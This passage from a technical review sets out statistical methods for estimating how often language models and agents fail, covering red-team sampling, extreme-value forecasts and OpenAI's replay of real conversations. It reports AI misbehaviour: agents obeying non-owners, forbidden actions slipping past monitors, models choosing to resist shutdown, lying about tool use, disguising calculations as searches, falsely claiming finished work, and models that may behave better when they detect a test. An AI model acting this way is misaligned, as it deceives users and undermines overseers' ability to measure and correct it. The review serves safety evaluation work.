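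Pernice and Aranguri also compared importance sampling with an extrapolation method on Qwen 3 4B. The model had not complied with any of the harmful prompts in 100 attempts each, and the task was to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did better with the same number of samples. However, they used a model with its refusal direction removed as the proposal and described no mixing or switching. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of proposal matters than that importance sampling is the weaker method.

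A proposal can also stop working when a laboratory changes its definition of a failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out that samples drawn to find one kind of failure may miss failures under a new definition. A laboratory might therefore have to rebuild its proposal whenever its policies or graders change. Their method avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model.

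Importance sampling over inputs resembles red teaming more closely, because it varies the prompts and not just the answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines methods of this kind that Wu and Hilton developed for small language models. The aim is to estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token, when the true probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so the estimate is zero. The methods also need the exact probability of every input. Researchers can calculate this when they define the input distribution themselves, but nobody has a formula for the probability of the messages that real users send.

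### Why human red-team results seldom qualify

Reweighting requires the probability of each prompt in real use and in testing, and a human red team usually has neither. Testers invent prompts from experience and imagination, so nobody can calculate the probability that a particular tester would have written a particular prompt. Selecting results for publication adds another unknown probability. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes an exercise in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. It presents 11 "representative" case studies, which include agents obeying people other than their owners. These studies show that such failures can happen, but they can't be reweighted because the probability that the exercise would produce and report each one is unknown.

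The probability of the prompt in real use, p(x), is just as hard to find. An invented fifty-word prompt has probably never appeared in a laboratory's logs, so counting exact matches would give it a weight of zero, even though many users may send something similar. The laboratory has to group it with similar requests and estimate how common the whole group is. This is the stratified method again, and it assumes that the red team's prompts are typical of their group. The rewriting experiment casts doubt on that assumption, since two wordings of the same request can differ in f(x) by a factor of a million.

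Testers also learn as they go, so q changes with every response they see. This need not cause bias if someone records the probability of each case at the time it is chosen. A program that chooses cases based on earlier results can record these probabilities and use them to weight the cases, but a human tester can't report them.

Selecting attacks by their results is more damaging. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, so the success rate was four times as high per submission as per chat. Weights based on the attacks' content could not correct for this, because selection depended on whether the attacks had worked.

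Red teams also leave gaps in q, since few testers spend time on requests that seem certain to succeed. Testing only hostile tasks would miss 2 of the office agent's 22 failures per 100,000 tasks. If only 0.01% of a user's tasks contained hostile content, it would miss about half of the 4 failures per 100,000.

Automated red teams remove one obstacle, because researchers can calculate how likely the attacking language model was to write each prompt. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains such models to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show that behaviour. However, p(x) is still unknown. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann says researchers also need to know how likely the triggering contexts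 are in deployment. She suggests measuring behaviour directly on real user data or building realistic simulated users. A simulated user is a language model, so it could supply a value of p(x) for any prompt, but the weights would be only as accurate as the simulation.

Researchers can also choose p by assumption. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, argue that attack success rates don't show how likely a violation is across a population of users. They estimate that probability for populations in which a stated fraction of users are adversarial. A laboratory can then see how the estimate changes with the fraction, but someone still has to find out the real fraction.

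### What a red team could record

A red team could avoid most of these problems by starting from real tasks. The laboratory would sort a large sample of them into strata, choose some at random from each stratum, and record the share chosen. It wouldn't need p(x) or q(x) for any individual task, because a task chosen with a probability of 1 in 200 stands for 200 real ones.

Suppose the office agent's developer has logs of a million tasks, of which 1,000 contain hostile content, 10,000 have unclear permissions and the rest are routine. The red team reruns a random selection from each group and gets these results:

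| Kind of task | Real tasks | Tests | Real tasks represented by each test | Failures in the tests | Estimated failures per million real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Unclear permissions | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Routine | 989,000 | 5,000 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 12 in 7,500, or 160 per 100,000. The weighted estimate is 30 per million, or 3 per 100,000.

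Testers will want to make some tasks harder, for example by rewriting a crude attack to be more convincing. This won't bias the estimate if they first run each task unchanged, record the two results separately, and apply the weight only to the unchanged task's result. The harder version's result shows what a more skilful attacker could achieve.

The log would have to include every attempt, even those the testers abandoned. If testers try a task several times, they should set the number of attempts in advance and record the share that failed. Stopping at the first failure and counting the task as one failure would overstate f(x).

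Reserving some tests for tasks drawn at random from all traffic would protect against gaps in the strata. If a tenth of all tests come from such a draw, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x) for every task in that traffic, so no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues' mixing applies the same principle to tokens. The random tasks also give the red team a chance to find failures nobody thought to look for.

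Even with a complete log, the reweighted estimate is unreliable when the tests find too few failures. In the example, a single routine failure would have raised the estimate from 3 to about 23 per 100,000. Finding none in 5,000 routine tests is only weak evidence that routine tasks rarely fail. If they failed 10 times in 100,000, more than three times the whole estimate, the red team would still have a 61% chance of seeing no routine failures.

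## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

A laboratory that tests an agent on 5,000 routine tasks and sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails on a fraction p of such tasks and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

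Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.06%, or 60 failures per 100,000 tasks. Lowering the limit to 1 per 100,000 requires 300,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails one test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching 1 per 100,000 requires roughly 474,000 tests in all.

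Even an agent that fails only once per 100,000 tasks will fail about 100 times in ten million. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so heavily that events almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after release.

### How far testing can go

A common reliability requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software meets such a figure. They imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

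t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. A 50% chance of a billion more requires a billion failure-free hours already. The formula also works approximately for tasks. After 5,000 tasks without a failure, an agent would have a 50% chance of completing the next 5,000 without one, but only a 0.5% chance of completing the next million without one.

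An observer who has reason to trust the system can start with a more favourable opinion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it is tested for 1,000 hours without failure. The observer can conclude that the system meets the requirement only by believing before the test that the chance is already 46%.

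A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. If four products from the same process all met a requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the fifth will meet it is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. A laboratory reasons this way when it trusts a new model because the previous ones behaved well. The argument also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

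Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If it gets one input a day in use, and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the wait is 1.3 years.

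AI agents are closer to this exception than flight-control software is, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once and many of the failure rates it cares about are far above one in a billion. OpenAI sampled about 700,000 conversations to measure GPT-5.4's production rates. If a sample of that size contained no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.4 per 100,000 conversations, which is low enough for many kinds of failure but not for a catastrophic one.

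Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that its basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test environment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. For an AI agent, the oracle is the grader. If the grader detects only half of all failures, n tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

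### What a clean red-team result shows

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's mind. Kaur works for a security vendor, but the argument uses only arithmetic that readers can check.

Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of the prompts that a test could include, and we want to know which. The chance of no failures in 520 prompts is 59% (0.999^520) if the rate is 0.1% and 77% (0.9995^520) if it is 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44% after seeing no failures.

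If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. This is strong evidence because a model that failed on 1% of prompts would usually fail about five times in 520. The table extends the comparison to a rarer failure. Ratios below 1 favour the lower failure rate.

| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio for no failures in 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio for one failure in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
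|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

These figures hold only if each prompt is an independent test, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. If each family has m prompts and results within a family have correlation ρ, a test of n prompts gives about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent prompts. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the rule-of-three limit rises from roughly 0.6% to 1.1%.

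Red teamers usually adapt each attempt to the model's last response, so their attempts are even less independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. A safe model here is one whose risk in use is acceptable, so a skilled red team may still break it. The likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) for a campaign that finds nothing and q₁/q₀ for one that succeeds.

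If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, neither result helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, although its attack success rate against unsafe models is the same. The result is informative only to the extent that q₁ and q₀ differ. In the 2025 agent contest that Zou and colleagues described, participants broke every agent at least once. The fact that they broke a particular agent therefore doesn't show whether it is safer than the others, although how often they succeeded might.

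A laboratory can estimate q₁ and q₀ by running the same kind of campaign against reference models, such as older models whose deployment failure rates it has already measured. However, if a new model behaves better because it detects the test, and the reference models did not detect it, a clean campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Multiplying the rates of smaller failures

Sometimes a serious failure requires several things to go wrong together, and testers can measure each of them separately. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action on 1 task in 1,000, and a monitoring system misses 1 attempt in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1 undetected attempt in 100,000 tasks. But if the agent makes these attempts mainly on confusing tasks, and the monitor misses half of the attempts on those, the true rate is closer to 1 in 2,000.

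Butler and Finelli studied this problem in systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not reveal any. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than would occur if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

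*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers prepare a starting point for each stage and run the agent from there. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten runs at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 runs support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same runs support that claim for only 10 attempts.

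The calculation assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in deployment, the agent is no more likely to pass a stage than it is when started from the prepared starting point. The tests don't check this assumption, and it could be false for an agent that learns from its earlier failures.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Engineers can extrapolate from stress tests of physical products because a product's lifetime usually changes smoothly with stress. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this does not work for software, which fails on specific combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress is too high. Their objection only partly applies to language models. A model may refuse a harmful request in 99 answers out of 100 and comply in the other, so testers can measure how close a query comes to causing a failure even if all the answers they see are harmless.

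Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. The method has five steps:

1. Collect m test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. Testers can sample many answers, use importance sampling, or calculate the probability of one specified answer directly.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, 10% has −0.8 and 50% has 0.4.
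3. Rank the queries by score. The i-th highest score is an estimate of the level that about i in every m queries will exceed. Call this share S.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast score of the riskiest query is −(log n + b)/a, which testers then convert back to a probability.

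Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability p of 1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 10% for the riskiest in 1,000. As the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p halves from 4.6 to 2.3. Extending the line halves −log p again for each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 32% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 56% for the riskiest in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves, and one of these, the Gumbel family, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel family for language models, but their reasons rest partly on an analogy with how models improve during training, so the experiments matter more than the theory.

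### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an attacking model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most cases, a failure meant producing one specified harmful sentence, because they could calculate the probability of a given sentence without having the model write thousands of answers.

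Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these last two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

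The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For a developer, this is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The method did better in a smaller experiment with a more realistic definition of failure. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted as failures any that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when the highest probability in the test was assumed to be the highest in deployment too.

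The experiment closest to testing an agent used multiple-choice questions, for example about whether to resist a shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under up to 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average and too low 24% of the time. Choosing an answer is very different from taking an action, and Jones and colleagues warn that these answers might not reflect more open-ended behaviour. Applying the method to a working agent would also take a lot of computing time, because running 1,000 tasks 100 times each requires 100,000 runs, and each run may last hours.

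A deployment failure rate is an average over all queries, so it differs from the riskiest query's elicitation probability. The fitted line can help estimate that average. In the worked example, by our calculation, the riskiest thousandth of queries would fail about 19% of the time, adding 19 failures per 100,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries would include only about one query from that group.

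Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when the test had 1,000 queries. But every query in their misuse experiments was an attempt to extract dangerous information. Such a forecast can provide the failure rate for hostile queries like these, but a laboratory still has to multiply that rate by the share of real use they make up.

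### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on the rewordings that Grok-3 had written for their harmful queries. They put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings into an evaluation set and treated the rest as a deployment. If a share F of the evaluation queries have an elicitation probability no higher than a threshold τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

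1 − F^n

For example, if 1 in 1,000 evaluation queries exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. Because the split was random, almost every query in the deployment set had other versions in the evaluation set. A harder test would keep every version of some queries out of the evaluation set.

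The formula also has no fitted line, so it cannot extrapolate beyond the riskiest query in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds a threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed the threshold. At that rate, a deployment of 10,000 queries would almost certainly include some that do.

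### A kind of query missing from the test

Both methods assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that forecasts can fail even when this is true. They took real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and used the straight-line method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters in size. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to the top scores from 250 prompts and forecast the result for 2,050 others from the same pool. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

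They divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is chance, which affects the top scores in the test and tends to make forecasts slightly too high. This fits the finding that fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. The second is that the true relationship may curve away from the straight line, which could make the forecast too high or too low. The third is that the test may lack a rare kind of query on which the model is much more likely to fail, which makes the forecast too low.

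The office agent from the earlier examples could have this last problem. If 0.01% of its tasks contain hostile content, a random test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including none. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and a line through them describes only how the agent fails on ordinary work. A deployment of 100,000 tasks would include about ten hostile ones. If the agent fails on 20% of those, there would be about two failures that the line does not account for. Engineers face the same difficulty when a product has two failure modes and only one appears in the stress test.

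A laboratory that knows about a rare kind of task can collect examples and fit a separate line to them, but more elaborate statistics would not help with a kind that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that nobody can forecast a model's behaviour on rare inputs from its behaviour on common ones alone if the two are largely unrelated. They propose training the model so that the line fits. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the typical reduction was about threefold.

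### When the queries change after release

Even a perfect test result may not carry over to deployment if the distribution of queries changes. Kaur describes a hypothetical model that fails on only one kind of query, which almost never appears in the test but makes up most of the model's real use. The model could pass thousands of tests and then fail on most of its work. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on the deployment failure rate unless the laboratory can relate the test distribution to the deployment distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past use or from a small trial release, but they acknowledge that users may use a more capable model in new ways.

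Parulekar and Liu warn that such shifts, whether accidental or caused by attackers, can make rare failures much more common. Attackers are the harder case because they move the distribution towards the queries most likely to cause failures. The attacking model in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not do this. It wrote every query from the same instructions and got no feedback on which ones had come close to working.

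A forecast can easily include some kinds of adaptation by attackers. If 1,000 attackers each try 100 queries in private and send only the most promising one, the riskiest query they send is the riskiest of 100,000. In the worked example, its elicitation probability would be 56% instead of 10%. A forecaster could allow for this by using 100,000 as the number of queries, as long as the attackers' queries still came from the same distribution as the test queries.

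Attackers can also move outside that distribution by rewriting a query that nearly worked. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can greatly raise the elicitation probability. Attackers can then share the queries that work, which makes those queries more common. A query with a 56% chance of causing a failure adds about half a failure per 100,000 queries if it makes up 1 in 100,000 of them. If people copy it until it makes up 1 in 1,000, it adds 56 failures per 100,000.

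Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release, using the elicitation probabilities of the queries that users send. A laboratory could then see the highest probabilities rising and refit the line before many failures had occurred. This would reduce the problem of changing queries, but it would help only with attacks that spread slowly enough for the laboratory to respond.

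## How well does replaying real conversations predict failure rates after release?

The accuracy of a forecast from test queries depends on how closely those queries match real ones. Before releasing new models, OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. Researchers take conversations that people had with an existing model, remove the model's last reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. This makes the test distribution q close to the deployment distribution p, so the share of new replies that fail is a forecast of the deployment failure rate, with no conversion factor or weights needed.

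### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the existing model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
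4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each category, and count the failures. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The grader is another model, GPT-5, which labels only the last reply. Because the same grader is used for both the forecast and the later count, a good match doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If it missed half of all hateful replies in both, the forecast could match the later count exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

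The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were kinds of prohibited content and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample excludes file attachments and traffic from the API, Codex and Enterprise, so the results provide little evidence about agents.

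### Forecasts and outcomes

Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure really occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and realised rates for 20 categories in each of three models and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-5.4's realised rates range from 2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, so even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with them if it ranks common failures above rare ones. For GPT-5.4, we calculate a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

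The simulation did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. It was right in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The exception was sexual content, which became more common with GPT-5.2 although the simulation had predicted a fall. For nine of the 13 cases, the researchers ran the simulation after the production results were already available. The other four cases are for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all of them right. Among the 14 smaller changes, it was right in 8, which is close to chance.

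The table shows the GPT-5.4 categories that Challenging Prompts do not cover, with all rates per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Simulation | Previous rate | Realised rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | previous rate |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't done | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 | previous rate |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | previous rate |
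| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | previous rate |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 | previous rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | previous rate |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | simulation |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 | simulation |
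| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | previous rate |
| Mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 | simulation |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for doing a calculation in the browser tool and passing it off as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

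### Did it beat the previous rate?

Williams and colleagues had stated in advance that they expected the simulation to be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline. To test this, they scored each forecast p against the K failures observed in N turns:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of p = K/N gets the lowest possible score. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis.

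This rule gives more weight to common failures. The simulation was penalized more for underestimating invented facts by a factor of 2.5 than for underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21, because invented facts were nine times as common. OpenAI also has trouble measuring invented facts. It suspected in the GPT-5.5 system card that removing personal details from conversations was producing false positives, and it notes in the GPT-5.6 card that the grader for this category has lower precision. By our calculation, leaving the category out would put the simulation ahead overall, but leaving out lying about tools as well would put it behind again. The average depends on too few categories to show which method is better.

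The simulation had a clearer advantage where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, only where the simulation's forecast differs from the previous rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, by our count, and the simulation was closer to the outcome in four of them. A large forecast change was therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the change would happen.

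### How the forecasts changed

The researchers filed their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule with a public registry on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts.

After seeing the results, the researchers corrected the Challenging Prompts calculation and a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The copying error had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. The next table shows how often the simulation scored better at each stage. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if each category were equally likely to favour either method.

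| Stage | Better than previous rate | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign that the researchers chose them to get a favourable result. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in the final analysis, but the researchers had changed that analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory. The 6 March forecasts, the only ones filed before release, did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin.

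OpenAI also published early forecasts for the 11 kinds of prohibited content in GPT-5.4's system card. Ten of the 11 were lower than the rates Williams and colleagues later measured, and the median error was a factor of about 1.9. The forecasts implied that hate, sexual content involving minors, and encouragement of emotional reliance would all be less common than with GPT-5.2, but their rates rose by factors of between 1.7 and 2.5. Some of the gap may be due to measurement, because the card and the paper give different rates even for GPT-5.2. The improved April simulation correctly predicted increases in hate and sexual content involving minors, so the good results for GPT-5.4 are due in large part to changes OpenAI made after the model was already in use.

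### Unrealistic replays and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Let A be its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, B its failure rate when replaying its own, and C its real failure rate. Then

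A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A/B measures the effect of changes in traffic, since the model and the replay software are the same in both. B/C measures how unrealistic the replay is, since the model and the traffic are the same. These two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the real failure rate even when both are large.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from B/C. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the B/C errors was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this mismatch. Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because the replay also has to reproduce what a website or file contained at the time.

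Changed traffic mattered less, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models that people used a few months apart. The prefixes came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, and the researchers measured the outcome from 12 to 26 March. Traffic can change quickly even without a new model, which helps explain why failure rates varied so much from week to week under a single model, although the largest changes came between models. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, even though these would have covered fewer seasons and kinds of use.

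A laboratory can also reduce the effect of an unrealistic replay by simulating the old model on the same conversations. If the replay produces too few failures for both models, the ratio between their simulated rates may still be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card compares models in this way. We tried a version of this method on the nine prohibited-content categories for GPT-5.4, multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change. The geometric mean error was a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the direct forecast and 1.6 for the previous rate. We made this calculation knowing the outcomes, and nine categories are too few to establish the advantage. But the method is easy to try, and it incorporates the previous rate.

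### Later models and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates, but its later forecasts are harder to check. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.5's card to 8.6 in GPT-5.6's, although OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Nearly all of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

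The replay itself seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error for prohibited content was a factor of 1.2, and most of the errors were small enough to be chance. For deception and similar misbehaviour, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance. These figures correspond to B/C alone, so they don't include the effect of changed traffic.

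OpenAI produced all of these results using its own models. No other laboratory appears to have published a comparable test, and outsiders can't repeat this one because they lack the real failure rates. Press coverage has done little to scrutinize the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, but omits that it failed to beat the previous-rate baseline.

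### Replaying public conversations

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outside auditors could predict failure rates by replaying public conversations. They used WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with production rates in 19 categories.

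The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, but failure rates from replaying them still correlated with production rates, at 0.65 on a logarithmic scale across categories and models. Ranking the models within a category by their WildChat rates gave an order that resembled the production order, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, even though the conversations predate that failure.

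Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with the public WildChat dataset and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent, private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

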